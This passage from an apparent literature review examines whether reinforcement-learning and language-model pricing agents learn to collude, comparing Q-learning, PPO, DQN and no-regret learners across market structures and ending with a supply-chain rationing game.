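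The preference for round numbers is still plausible. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, find similar peaks at multiples of five in an experiment on contributions to a shared pool. Evans and Ganesh see no particular reason for people to favour 15 in the duopoly, but that peak may have another cause, because 15 each is also the joint-profit benchmark. The Nash quantities of 20 and 15 are also round numbers, so even the main peaks may partly reflect the same preference.

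The experiment gave students an opportunity to cooperate. Gates and Westcott explain that each pair stayed together for 25 rounds, the first three for practice. In one version, students saw only their own profit table, and in round 24 the total output of 14 of the 16 pairs supported the Cournot prediction. In the other version, students could also see their rival's profits, and the results did not significantly favor any one of three totals: the Cournot total of 40, the cartel total of 30, or the total of 60 at which profits disappear.

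Evans and Ganesh pool the two versions, so their model has to attribute the whole spread to differences in skill. But the students who knew more were further from the Nash prediction, which is hard to explain if distance from Nash measures a lack of skill. A pair that has settled on 15 each may understand the game very well. It would help to analyze the two versions separately and check whether low outputs occur in pairs. If the peak at 15 reflects cooperation, it should be higher when students can see each other's profits, but if it reflects a preference for round numbers, it should be the same in both versions.

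Behaviour also changed over time. Gates and Westcott considered what a firm could do if its rival made a small profitable move at its expense. They tracked how often pairs chose outputs at which at least one firm could not respond in a way that both recovered its loss and left the rival worse off than before. With full information, pairs chose such outputs 75% as often as random play would in the first round, but only 36% as often over all 25 rounds. Chen and colleagues similarly found that retailers became more rational with repetition. A λ fixed for each person averages over this learning.

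Evans and colleagues identify another weakness in the KL penalty, which is that it ignores how close two actions are to each other. If the prior is last round's choice of 20, moving to 21 and moving to 32 both carry an infinite penalty. They propose using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move from the prior, so that the penalty is 1 for moving to 21 and 12 for moving to 32. In the contribution experiment, players had 40 tokens and mostly changed their contribution by fewer than five from one round to the next, which fits this kind of penalty. Evans and colleagues have not yet trained agents with it.

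### ADAGE and the prospect of predicting new markets

In *ADAGE* (2025), Evans, Ganesh and colleagues replace the search over 42 combinations with a second learning agent. This outer agent chooses μ and σ, and the simulated producers adapt to the penalties they receive. The outer agent's reward increases as the simulated prices get closer to those in the experiment. On the same price-forecasting data as before, the root mean squared error was 0.007, compared with 0.017 for the equilibrium and 0.026 for agents without a penalty. The mean absolute errors, in the same order, were 0.005, 0.010 and 0.013.

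Rounded to two decimals, the root mean squared errors are identical to those in the 2024 table, so the new method automates the fitting without visibly improving accuracy. The rivals again had no fitted parameters. Evans and colleagues also tried fitting a separate λ for each simulated producer, but this fitted less well than a distribution. They attribute the difference to each simulated producer standing for many different participants. Replacing the outer agent with a standard statistical search method also gave worse results, though they left that method at its default settings.

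ADAGE's broader purpose is to answer the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 objection that decision rules estimated under one policy may stop applying when the policy changes, because people adapt. An agent that observes the new conditions can adapt too. This is the best reason to prefer a learning model to a curve drawn through the observed choices, since the curve cannot predict choices in a market that nobody has yet studied. A simple test of this advantage would be to fit μ and σ to the Cournot duopoly data and use them unchanged to predict the triopolies, but Evans and Ganesh fitted the two markets separately.

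## Does the choice of learning rule decide the outcome?

The evidence for collusion comes mostly from Q-learning agents, while much of the evidence for the one-shot equilibrium comes from policy-gradient agents. The findings may therefore conflict partly because the studies used different learning rules. When researchers keep the market fixed and change the learning rule, prices change. But studies that all use PPO also reach conflicting results, so knowing which algorithm a firm uses isn't enough to predict its prices.

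### Three learning rules in three markets

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular Q-learning with PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN). DQN replaces the Q-table with a neural network and trains it on random samples of stored experience. Two firms each choose from 15 prices, knowing what both charged in the last round.

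The first market is the logit duopoly that Calvano's group used. In the other two, goods are identical and cost nothing to make, and demand is 1 minus the lower price, so the monopoly price is 0.5. The third also limits each firm to 0.6 units. The table shows approximate profit indices over 20 runs. The last column, calculated from the profit formulas, gives the index at each one-shot equilibrium in which both firms charge the same price.

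| Market | PPO | DQN | Tabular Q-learning | Equilibria on the price grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.02 and 0.12 |
| Identical goods | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.27 |
| Identical goods, limited capacity | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0, 0.27 and 0.49 |

A price grid creates extra equilibria because firms can't undercut by a tiny amount. In the second market, the lowest prices are 0, 1/14 and 2/14. If both firms charge 1/14, the only lower price is zero, so neither gains by undercutting. With limited capacity, both charging 2/14 is also an equilibrium. Each firm earns 0.061, and a firm that undercut could sell only 0.6 units and would earn 0.043. PPO's index of 0.34 is therefore within the range of one-shot equilibria and doesn't show that the agents stopped competing. DQN's results are also within this range or very close to it.

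Q-learning behaves differently in the logit market, although 0.6 is only slightly above the roughly 0.5 that random pricing earns there. In the markets with identical goods, Deng and colleagues report that the Q-learners mostly charged close to the monopoly price. But joint profit in those markets depends only on the lower price, so an index of 0.5 means the lower price was often far from the monopoly level.

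The agents also differ in more than their learning rule. The Q-learners trained for a million rounds and the other agents for 100,000. The printed procedure for DQN maximises average profit per round, whereas the Q-learners discount future profits.

Results also vary within Q-learning. When two Q-learners had different learning rates, the faster one charged less and earned more. Q-learners that saw only their own last one or two prices ended near the Nash price in the logit market. The collusion view predicts this, because an agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. But prices rose again when the agents remembered three of their own prices, although they still couldn't see their rival's. Hiding the rival's price made little difference to PPO and DQN.

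Deng and colleagues suggest that Q-learning sustains high prices because it updates its table immediately after each round, while DQN's random sampling of old experience breaks up the pattern. Other results count against this explanation. SAC also learns from stored experience, yet Frick's SAC agents kept prices above the Nash level. In the airline study discussed below, DQN agents colluded more when they stored more experience.

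### Mixed pairs

Deng and colleagues also had new PPO and DQN agents learn against a trained Q-learner that no longer updated its table. In the logit market, the Q-learner's average price was about 1.8 against DQN and 1.75 against PPO, while the new agents settled at about 1.6. By the demand formula, the best one-round replies to the Q-learner's prices are 1.61 and 1.59, so the new agents had learned to price close to the best reply. Their profit indices were mostly above 1, so they usually earned more than a cartel member would. The Q-learner's index was around 0.

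The trained Q-tables evidently didn't punish steady undercutting enough to deter it. This agrees with the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in which a well-planned deviation was profitable. Any competent learner should be able to exploit a rival that no longer adapts, so the result doesn't show that PPO makes markets more competitive.

The experiment that paired PPO with DQN is harder to interpret. It used two parallel markets, one for training each agent, and every 1,000 rounds the experimenters copied each agent's latest network into the other market, so each agent faced a rival that changed abruptly. Deng and colleagues conclude that mixing algorithms makes high prices less likely, but some of their results contradict this. Mixing raised prices in PPO's training market with identical goods. PPO charged about 0.4 there and DQN charged more, whereas two PPO agents earned almost nothing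 above the Nash profit of zero.

### Seven learners over ten million rounds

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer comparison, run as a baseline for its work on language models. Two firms sell identical goods that cost 0.10 to make and choose from 21 prices up to 0.36, the most buyers will pay. The firm with the lower price sells all 1,000 units, and firms that charge the same price split the sales. The one-shot equilibrium prices on this grid are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

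Three of the seven learning rules use only the firm's own profits:

- UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the price with the highest average profit so far, plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried.
- Exp3 chooses prices at random and favours those that have earned more.
- BM-RM combines several copies of a rule like Exp3 to obtain a stronger guarantee, described below.

PPO also observes the rival's price. The other three rules use the rival's price to work out what every price on the grid would have earned. One of them, weighted fictitious play, chooses the best reply to the rival's past prices, giving recent ones more weight.

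Bichler and colleagues paired each rule with every other rule and with a copy of itself, for a total of 28 markets. They ran each market ten times for ten million rounds and measured prices in the last 250 rounds. In 25 markets, the price ended within the equilibrium range. The table shows the other three, with a price index that runs from 0 at cost to 1 at the highest price.

| Market | Final price | Price index | NashConv |
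|---|---|---|---|
| UCB against UCB | 0.343 | 0.93 | 217 |
| PPO against weighted fictitious play | 0.219 | 0.46 | 87 |
| UCB against PPO | 0.166 | 0.25 | 47 |
| The other 25 markets | at most 0.126 | at most 0.10 | at most 7.1 |

NashConv is the total amount that the two firms could gain if each switched to its best fixed price while its rival's behaviour stayed the same. When two UCB agents both charge 0.343, each earns about 121.5 per round, but either could earn 230 by charging one step less. Each could therefore gain about 108.5, so NashConv is about 217. For comparison, a monopolist would earn 260 per round.

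These UCB agents can't be using threats, because they ignore the rival's past prices. A more likely explanation is that UCB chooses without randomness. Two copies that start the same way try the same prices in the same rounds, always split the sales, and therefore find that higher prices earn more. This resembles the coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found in Q-learning.

PPO's result against fictitious play is more relevant to collusion. Fictitious play follows its rival's recent prices, so a firm that charges more today will face a higher price tomorrow. PPO takes future profits into account and may have learned to exploit this. If so, PPO can learn to keep prices high when its rival is predictable. It may price competitively against a copy of itself because a rival that is still learning is harder to predict.

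Part of the pattern follows from a mathematical result about regret. A firm has no external regret if, in the long run, no single fixed price would have earned more against the prices its rival actually charged. To have no swap regret, the firm must also have been unable to earn more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged the first. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that two firms with no swap regret can each earn at most the margin of one grid step, which is 13 per round in this market. Firms that meet only the weaker condition, no external regret, can in principle sustain high prices forever. BM-RM satisfies the stricter condition and Exp3 only the weaker one, although Exp3 also ended up competing in these simulations.

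Pairs of firms converged within 10,000 rounds when both used a learning rule that could work out the profit from every price. When neither did, they took a median of 600,000 rounds, and some took several million.

### PPO agents that keep prices high

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, found higher prices with PPO. They simulated two airlines selling seats on the same route. Each has 8,800 seats to sell over 20 rounds, after which the game restarts with full stock. Demand follows the usual logit formula, scaled to 1,000 customers per round. Limited stock makes undercutting less attractive and raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, while the joint-profit price remains 1.925.

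Across 100 pairs, PPO reached an average collusion index of 0.43 by the end of training, and DQN reached 0.23. The index is similar to the profit index but is lower when the firms' profits are unequal. This collusion occurred even though the agents can see which round they are in, so backward induction implies that they should compete in every round.

An index of 0.43 represents little extra profit here. Monopoly profit is only about 11% above competitive profit, compared with 51% in the logit market without stock limits, so the PPO agents earned roughly 5% more than competitive firms would. The price grid also starts at about 1.65, and two firms pricing at random on it would have an ordinary profit index between 0.4 and 0.5.

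The path of prices is better evidence that the agents learned something. Prices first fell to the competitive level and then rose together as the agents explored less. But the PPO agents punished price cuts only weakly. They started each 20-round game with high prices, gradually undercut each other, and tended to raise prices again after a deviation.

Friedrich and colleagues also got PPO to compete by training it on a very large number of parallel games. Prices fell quickly to the competitive level and stayed there. They suggest that an agent can't work out its rival's policy from so many different games. This explanation is puzzling, because the rival uses the same policy in all of them, so more games should make that policy easier to identify.

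In a footnote, Frick reports an even higher profit index, above 0.8, which PPO reached after about 5,000 rounds in the logit market without stock limits. The agents did this by charging high prices regardless of what their rival did.

Such prices seem unlikely to last, because policy-gradient agents should learn to undercut a rival that doesn't respond. For comparison, Wang (2022), in *Will Algorithms Learn to Collude?*, tested agents that learn only an average price or quantity and observe nothing about the past, so they can't respond to a rival's earlier moves. They ended at the Nash equilibrium in every market tested, including the same logit duopoly.

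Wang used the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it would change the policy's probabilities. When a Gaussian policy learns only its mean, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by the policy's variance. Wang's agents are therefore closely related to those in Shi and Zhang's theorem, and Wang's results extend the theorem's prediction for memoryless agents to price competition with two or three firms.

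### What could explain the disagreement

The table compares the settings for the policy-gradient agents in the five studies.

| Study | Prices | What each agent observes | Length of the game | Rounds per update | Training length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 15 prices | Both last prices | No fixed end | Not stated | 100,000 rounds | Near Nash in two markets, 0.34 with limited capacity |
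| Bichler and colleagues | 21 prices | Includes the rival's price | No fixed end | 25 | 10 million rounds | Near Nash in five of seven pairings |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 15 prices | Both last prices, both stocks and the round | 20 rounds | 20 | 20,000 rounds | 0.43, but competitive with many parallel games |
| Frick | Continuous | Both last prices | No fixed end | Not stated | About 5,000 rounds to reach the result | Above 0.8 |
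| Wang | Continuous | Nothing about the past | No fixed end | Not stated | Not stated | Nash |

Several of these differences can't explain the disagreement by themselves. Agents reached both high and low prices whether they chose from a grid or a continuous range. Deng and colleagues used the same demand formula as Frick and showed their agents the same information, yet one study found an index near 0 and the other found one above 0.8. Extra information doesn't explain the airline result either. When Friedrich and colleagues hid the rival's stock, PPO's index fell only from 0.43 to 0.41, and when they hid the current round, it fell to 0.36. The game also had a fixed end, which should have made collusion harder.

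Limited stock is also an unlikely cause, since both PPO and DQN competed more when stock was tighter. But tighter stock also raises the competitive price from which the index is measured, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret.

Training length fits the pattern better. The two shortest runs, of about 5,000 and 20,000 rounds, produced the high prices, while agents that trained for 100,000 rounds or more mostly competed. In Frick's case, the high prices may be partly left over from the start of training. An untrained network that charges a price in the middle of the allowed range, about 1.70, would already have an index of 0.7 if its choices varied little. PPO implementations often collect about 2,000 rounds before each update, so 5,000 rounds would allow only two updates. To exceed 0.8, though, the agents must have raised their prices to about 1.74, so the starting point can't be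 the whole explanation.

It explains even less of the airline result, because prices there fell before they rose. But Friedrich and colleagues reduced PPO's reward for randomness from 0.03 to 0.0001 over the first three quarters of training. The agents may have stopped testing lower prices while their own were still high, as Abada and colleagues argue happens in Q-learning. A longer run with continued exploration would show whether prices fall again.

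The amount of data per update probably matters too, since Friedrich and colleagues turned collusion into competition by adding parallel games. But it can't be the only factor, because Bichler and colleagues updated PPO after every 25 rounds, almost as often as in the airline study, and their PPO agents still competed when paired with each other.

The two studies also differ in how strongly each update changes the policy. In the airline study, PPO goes through its data 20 times per update, split into ten groups each time. If the data come from a single game, it makes 200 adjustments from only 20 rounds. Friedrich and colleagues found that more passes through the same data increased collusion. Their results on the number of groups are unclear, because they write in the text that more groups reduce collusion but in a figure caption that more groups increase it.

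PPO's clipping could cause repeated passes to raise prices. A larger batch makes a plain policy-gradient update less noisy without changing its average direction. But after many passes, clipping limits the effect of both large and moderate successes, so the update depends more on whether a price did well than on how well it did. Noise could then hide the small advantage of undercutting. Nobody has tested this explanation in a pricing game. Bichler and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.05, which is 200 times the airline study's 0.00025. Within the airline study, lower learning rates led to more competition, so this difference isn't a simple explanation.

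Conflicting findings on PPO are another sign that settings matter. Friedrich and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler as evidence that PPO colludes in ordinary repeated price competition, but the same team reported in 2025 that PPO competes in that kind of market.

The learning rule affects prices, but "PPO" covers many different learning rules in practice. None of these studies shows that two PPO agents sustain high prices through strong threats. Frick's agents ignored their rivals' prices, and the airline agents punished price cuts only weakly. When PPO produces high prices, the by-product view currently explains them better than the collusion view.

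### An experiment that could settle it

Friedrich and colleagues have published their code, as has Frick, so researchers could start by running both programs in the same logit duopoly without stock limits. They could then vary three settings independently: the number of rounds per update (say 20, 200 and 2,000), the number of passes through the data (1 or 20), and whether exploration fades or continues. This gives 12 combinations, each needing about 100 pairs of agents.

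Every combination should run for a long time and for the same number of updates, because agents with large batches would otherwise have less opportunity to learn. At 2,000 rounds per update, 10,000 updates take 20 million rounds, only twice as many as in the seven-learner comparison. The experimenters should also start some pairs at low prices and others at high prices, and train a second set of agents without memory.

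If high prices eventually disappear under every combination, they were a temporary stage of training. If the high prices last only when exploration fades, the agents stopped testing alternatives too soon. If small batches and repeated passes keep prices high even after equal numbers of updates, the cause is how PPO uses its data. If agents without memory charge as much as agents with memory, threats aren't needed to explain the prices.

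The collusion view would gain support if agents with memory kept prices high in long runs with large batches and continued exploration, while agents without memory did not. The experimenters would then need to freeze each pair of agents and compute the most profitable strategy against each agent, allowing for strategies that deviate for several rounds. If even that strategy gained almost nothing, PPO would have learned to enforce high prices.

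## How market structure changes what sellers learn

The studies that disagree about PPO also use different markets, which may explain part of the disagreement. Economic theory predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when a market has more sellers or when their goods are identical. These predictions describe what patient, rational firms could sustain, and learning agents match them only loosely.

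### More firms need more patience

Suppose n Cournot firms use grim trigger, so that any departure from the cartel output sends them all to the one-shot equilibrium forever. In the example market, where the price is 2.4 minus 0.04 times total output and production is free, each firm earns 144/(n + 1)² in the one-shot equilibrium and 36/n in the cartel. A firm that replies best while the others keep to the cartel output earns 9(n + 1)²/n² for one round. Keeping to the cartel pays if γ is at least the one-round gain divided by the gap between the deviation profit and the Nash profit, which simplifies to

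γ ≥ (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n)

The formula holds for any linear demand curve and any constant marginal cost that all firms share. With three firms, each earns 12 in the cartel and 9 in the one-shot equilibrium, and a firm that deviates alone from the cartel earns 16, so the threshold is 4/7. Compared with the duopoly, the loss per round of punishment rises from 2 to 3, but the one-round gain from deviating rises proportionally more, from 2.25 to 4.

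The same calculation applies to firms that set prices. If goods are identical, a firm that barely undercuts the cartel price takes the whole market for one round, then earns zero profit during the punishment, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n. For the logit market, the demand formula has to be solved numerically.

| Firms | Quantities, linear demand | Prices, logit demand | Prices, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
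| 2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The Q-learning experiments mostly use a discount factor of 0.95, far above every threshold in the table. At that level, even 73 Cournot firms could sustain the cartel. High prices therefore remain an equilibrium when an experimenter adds a third or fourth agent. If prices fall anyway, the agents probably find that equilibrium harder to learn.

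### What happens when experimenters add sellers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that research on pricing algorithms is almost entirely about duopolies, although laboratory experiments with people confirm that collusion is harder with more firms. The few simulations with more agents mostly show the same effect. In the Q-learning experiment by Calvano's group, the profit index fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The agents also had much more to learn, because each Q-table grew from 3,375 entries to 50,625 and then 759,375. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) describes simulations in which profits fell quickly as firms were added but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten.

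Frick found a smaller drop in profits with SAC, from about 0.30 with two agents to 0.25 with three. The share of cases in which a one-round price cut was unprofitable fell from 36% to 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. With four agents, profits were lower still, and many price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 rounds, twice as many as with two agents.

Adding sellers moved the agents closer to competition on the index but raised their profits relative to what competing firms would earn. In the logit market, pricing to maximize joint profit earns each firm 51% more than the Nash profit with two firms, 108% more with three and 147% more with four. The Q-learning indices therefore correspond to profits 44%, 69% and 82% above the Nash level. For SAC, the figures are 15% with two agents and 27% with three.

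Labarthe (2024), in *Strategies and Equilibria on Selected Markets*, tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) in Cournot markets. DDPG learns a single quantity for each situation instead of a probability distribution, and explores by adding random noise. The profit index was 0.26 with two firms and −0.08 with four, but Labarthe also changed demand, costs and the exploration schedule between the two markets. In the two-firm market, letting each agent store 2,000 past rounds instead of 1,000 lowered the index from 0.26 to 0.08, a drop more than half as large as the difference between the two markets.

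The duopoly result is also weak evidence of collusion. Agents that ignored future profits had an index of 0.21, and Labarthe did not see agents punish deviations. Cartel profit in this market is less than 10% above Nash profit, so an index of 0.26 means a gain of only about 2.5%.

Bichler and colleagues report an exception to the usual pattern. Their agents were large language models that read the price history each round and replied with a price. In the market with identical goods and a price ceiling of 0.36, three agents ended at an average market price of 0.26, while four settled at the ceiling. Each result comes from a single run, so the results don't show how often four sellers keep prices high.

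Experimenters also need to recalculate the competitive benchmark when they add sellers. On a price grid with identical goods, n sellers that all charge m steps above cost are in a one-shot equilibrium only if m is at most n/(n − 1). The equilibrium markup can therefore be as high as two steps in a duopoly, but only one step with three or more sellers.

### Why identical goods discipline learners

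Undercutting is much more profitable when goods are identical. Starting from the joint-profit price, the best one-round price cut raises a firm's profit by about 22% in the logit duopoly, but almost doubles it when the cheaper seller takes every customer.

Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, prove the profit limit mentioned earlier for two firms with no swap regret. Their proof uses correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may recommend a price to each firm and no firm gains by replacing any recommended price with another. Over time, the prices of two firms with no swap regret come to form a correlated equilibrium, even though nobody sends a signal. If the firms have equal costs, then in every such equilibrium each earns at most one grid step times demand at the lowest price above cost.

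Suppose the highest price either firm ever charges is m steps above cost. A firm charging this price sells only when its rival charges the same, and then earns m/2 steps for each unit the market buys. If it charged one step less, it would win the whole market and earn m − 1 steps per unit, which is more whenever m is above 2. If the rival is always cheaper, the firm sells nothing and would gain by matching or undercutting, unless the rival is already selling at cost. So no sale can take place at a top price more than two steps above cost, and the same argument applies to the next price down. At two steps, the firms split the market and each earns one step for each unit the market buys.

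The weaker guarantee, no external regret, leaves room for high prices because it compares a firm's profit only with what one fixed price would have earned. Suppose production is free, buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 1, and n firms always charge the same random price and split the sale equally. Let the price exceed p with probability U/p for every p between U and 1. A firm that always charged p would win the sale with that probability, so it would earn U on average. If each firm earns U under the shared price, no fixed price does better. The shared price averages U × (1 + ln(1/U)), and each firm earns 1/n of that. Setting this equal to U gives U = e^(1−n).

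Two firms can together earn 74% of the monopoly profit, three can earn 41%, four 20% and five 9%. These figures agree with the numerical results of Maiti and colleagues, who also prove that the limit falls exponentially with the number of firms for any demand curve that never slopes upward. The arrangement isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a firm about to charge a high price knows its rivals will do the same and can undercut them.

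One seller with no swap regret isn't always enough to bring prices down. Maiti and colleagues construct a duopoly in which one firm has no swap regret, the other has no external regret, and both earn a large share of the monopoly profit. With three or more firms, profits are guaranteed to be low for everyone if two of the firms have no swap regret. These results don't predict what a particular learner will do if its only guarantee is no external regret.

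Experiments that change only the goods and keep the same learner give mixed results. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, PPO priced near the one-shot equilibrium whether the goods were differentiated or identical. Bichler and colleagues saw the same, and cite *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) for a similar finding about most simpler learners. Language models showed the clearest difference. They priced near the joint-profit level in the logit market, and switching to identical goods, which strengthens the incentive to undercut, lowered their prices but did not make them competitive. Buyers kept only 15% of the available surplus, which corresponds to a price index of about 0.85.

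### Quantities against prices

A firm's best reply to its rival also depends on whether the firms choose quantities or prices. If a Cournot duopolist cuts its output by one unit, its rival's best reply is to expand by half a unit. When firms set prices for differentiated goods, the best reply to a higher price is usually a higher price. In the linear example with a one-shot price of 2/3, a firm's best reply is to raise its price by a quarter of its rival's increase. If one firm accidentally moves towards the cartel outcome, its rival's best reply therefore partly offsets the move in a quantity game and somewhat reinforces it in a price game.

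Simulated firms produced low output in the early work of Waltman and Kaymak, *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008). They regard Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusive behaviour without punishment or communication. In *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (2011), Waltman presents the work as a study of boundedly rational firms, not of pricing software.

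Memoryless Q-learners that set prices ended close to the Nash level. The learners in the two studies explored differently, so the contrast with those that set quantities doesn't show that quantity competition favours high prices. When Wang used one memoryless policy-gradient method for both price and quantity competition, it reached the Nash equilibrium in each.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, January 2026) has language models play a more complicated quantity game. The price is a constant times total output to the power ε, where ε is negative. Each firm can also invest up to 20% of its profit at the starting equilibrium in lowering its unit cost, and the benefit lasts one period. The models are given their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formulas that connect them.

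The models chose well against rivals that always played the Nash strategy or chose the best response to recent output. Against each other, they produced less than the Nash quantity. Prices reached up to 200% of the Nash price (double) according to the main text, but up to 200% above it (triple) according to the abstract. Even a doubling is hard to interpret without a joint-profit benchmark. For two firms with equal, constant unit costs, twice the Nash price would be the full monopoly price if ε were −2/3, but well below it if ε were −0.8.

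Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models weren't simply failing to optimise, because they played well against the other rivals and their investment stayed closer to the optimum than their output did. In markets with several unequal firms, small firms produced close to their Nash output or more, while medium and large ones produced less. This makes a built-in habit of low production less likely, but it doesn't establish that the models held back to avoid retaliation, which a forced-deviation test would examine directly. Requiring the largest firms to play their best response to the market returned prices to the Nash level, so the high prices depended on those firms' restraint.

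### Taking turns

In most simulations, all firms set prices simultaneously. Klein's 2021 study used Q-learning with two firms that take turns, so each sets its price knowing what its rival will charge until the rival's next turn. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) traces this setting to a 1988 model by Maskin and Tirole. With few available prices, Klein's agents could settle on a constant high price. With more available prices, they increasingly cycled through prices, and *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* notes that their profits fell.

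These patterns are called Edgeworth cycles. Suppose two firms with no costs take turns choosing whole-number prices up to 10, and one buyer per round goes to the cheaper firm. The first firm charges 10, the second charges 9, and they keep undercutting each other by 1 until the price reaches 1. The first firm then gives up a sale and returns to 10, because it expects to profit as prices fall again. The average price paid over the ten rounds is 4.6, compared with at most 2 in a one-shot equilibrium with simultaneous moves. The firm that raises the price earns 20 per cycle and its rival earns 26, so each would prefer the other to raise it.

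Average prices can therefore be high even though the firms constantly undercut each other. An experimenter who measures only the average might mistake the cycle for weak collusion, and measuring prices at a single moment could give almost any result. Carissimo and colleagues list cycles as the typical outcome when Q-learners take turns setting prices, and constant prices as the typical outcome when they set them simultaneously. However, the studies they compare also differ in their demand and price grids, so timing may not be the only cause.

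### Capacity limits

In Bertrand–Edgeworth competition, firms have limited capacity, so a firm can't serve everyone it attracts by undercutting. Suppose demand is 1 minus the price, production is free, and each firm can make 0.6 units, as in Deng and colleagues' third market. Suppose also that the cheaper firm serves the buyers willing to pay most and the rest turn to its rival. If both firms charge zero, one of them can raise its price to 0.2, sell 0.2 units to the buyers its rival can't serve, and earn 0.04. Pricing at cost is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

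No other pair of fixed prices is stable either. The firms undercut each other until the price falls to about 0.067, where selling all 0.6 units also earns 0.04. Below that, a firm does better by returning to 0.2. In the one-shot equilibrium, both firms choose prices at random between about 0.067 and 0.2 and earn 0.04 on average.

This profit is 32% of the 0.125 that each firm would earn in a cartel. PPO's index in Deng and colleagues' market was 0.34, measured from a profit of zero. If unserved buyers there turn to the dearer firm, PPO earned almost exactly what competing firms would. (The equilibria on the price grid listed earlier assume that the dearer firm sells nothing.)

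Capacity limits also weaken punishment, because firms can't flood the market. In this example, the threshold for sustaining the joint-profit price with grim trigger rises from 0.50 without limits to 0.60 when each firm can make 0.6 units, and to 0.83 when each can make 0.3. At 0.3 units, the one-shot price is already 0.40, not far below the cartel's 0.50. Tight capacity can therefore raise prices while making collusion harder. Friedrich and colleagues' airline agents also competed more when they had fewer seats, though their market differs from this one in many ways.

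### Seeing rivals' prices

Visible prices can help sustain collusion, because a firm must detect a price cut before it can punish one. They can also increase competition, because a firm that sees its rival's price and knows demand can calculate the most profitable undercut. In the long simulations with identical goods, learners that used rivals' prices in this second way became competitive much sooner. Publishing total output in the sticky-price Cournot market also brought firms to the one-shot equilibrium faster.

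Limiting what sellers observe can lower prices, and this effect is more visible among agents that can learn to respond to rivals. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, hiding rivals' prices made some Q-learners competitive but hardly affected PPO. Bichler and colleagues started with language models that priced near the monopoly level in the logit market. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely.

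Hiding prices was less effective when two differently designed language-model agents sold identical goods. One agent saw full price histories and the other worked from summaries. When both could see prices, the market price averaged 0.356 late in the run, just below the ceiling. When the agent using summaries couldn't see its rival's price, the average was 0.26, still about twice the highest one-shot equilibrium price. That agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Each result again comes from a single run.

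In Possnig's theory, whether the Nash quantity is stable depends on how agents record past prices, which suggests why a simple comparison of visible and hidden prices may mislead.

### Which features have the strongest evidence

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the number of firms. Theory, laboratory experiments and simulations with Q-learning and SAC mostly show that more sellers lower the profit index, though the effect is small with SAC. The evidence on identical goods is the next strongest. It includes a strong proof, but the proof covers only learners without swap regret, and other agents respond less predictably. Seeing rivals' prices clearly affects some agents, but the direction of the effect depends on how they use the information.

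Theory clearly shows how capacity limits move the competitive benchmark, but there is little evidence about how they affect learning. The evidence on timing comes mainly from Klein's Q-learners. The evidence is weakest on the choice between quantities and prices, because the studies that found high prices in Cournot markets also differed from the pricing studies in their agents, exploration schedules or demand.

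The missing experiment would train one policy-gradient method, with memory and fixed settings, in a single demand system. Markets of two, three and four firms would compete on quantity in one set of runs and on price in another, with memoryless agents as a control. Repeating the runs at two discount factors, 0.55 and 0.95, would help explain any effect of the number of firms. In linear Cournot with identical goods, grim trigger can sustain the full cartel with two firms at either discount factor, but with three firms only at 0.95. If adding a third firm lowers profits equally at both values, the cause is probably the difficulty of learning. A much larger drop at 0.55 would suggest that the agents respond to the incentives the theory describes.

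## Rationing, ordering delays and prices in supply chains

Firms in a supply chain trade with one another, so one firm's ordering mistake changes the demand its supplier faces. When these firms coordinate their orders, they waste less stock and leave fewer customers waiting, whereas price coordination among competing sellers makes buyers pay more.

### Asking for more than you need

A supplier has 90 units, and two retailers each have customers for 50. Each retailer may ask for up to 100, and the supplier divides its stock in proportion to the requests. A retailer that asks for x while its rival asks for r therefore receives

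90 × x / (x + r)

In the laboratory version, a retailer earns 5 on each unit it sells and loses 2 on each unit left over, so it wants exactly 50 units. Setting the formula equal to 50 gives x = 1.25r, so the retailer's best reply is to ask for 25% more than its rival, up to the limit of 100.

If both retailers honestly ask for 50, each receives 45 and would like to ask for 62.5. If both do so, each still receives 45, and the best reply rises to 78, then 98, then 100. (These figures ignore the rule that requests must be whole numbers.)

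| Rival's request | Best reply | Profit from best reply | Profit from matching the rival | Profit from asking for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5 | 250 | 225 | 230 |
| 62.5 | 78.1 | 250 | 225 | 239 |
| 78.1 | 97.7 | 250 | 225 | 249 |
| 97.7 | 100 | 228 | 225 | 228 |
| 100 | 100 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

The equilibrium is for both to ask for 100. Requests have doubled by then, yet each retailer still gets 45 units.

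Collusion can't raise profits in this game. The supplier always allocates 90 units, so the retailers earn a combined 450 whenever neither receives more than it can sell. The joint-profit benchmark therefore equals the Nash profit, so computing the profit index would require dividing by zero.

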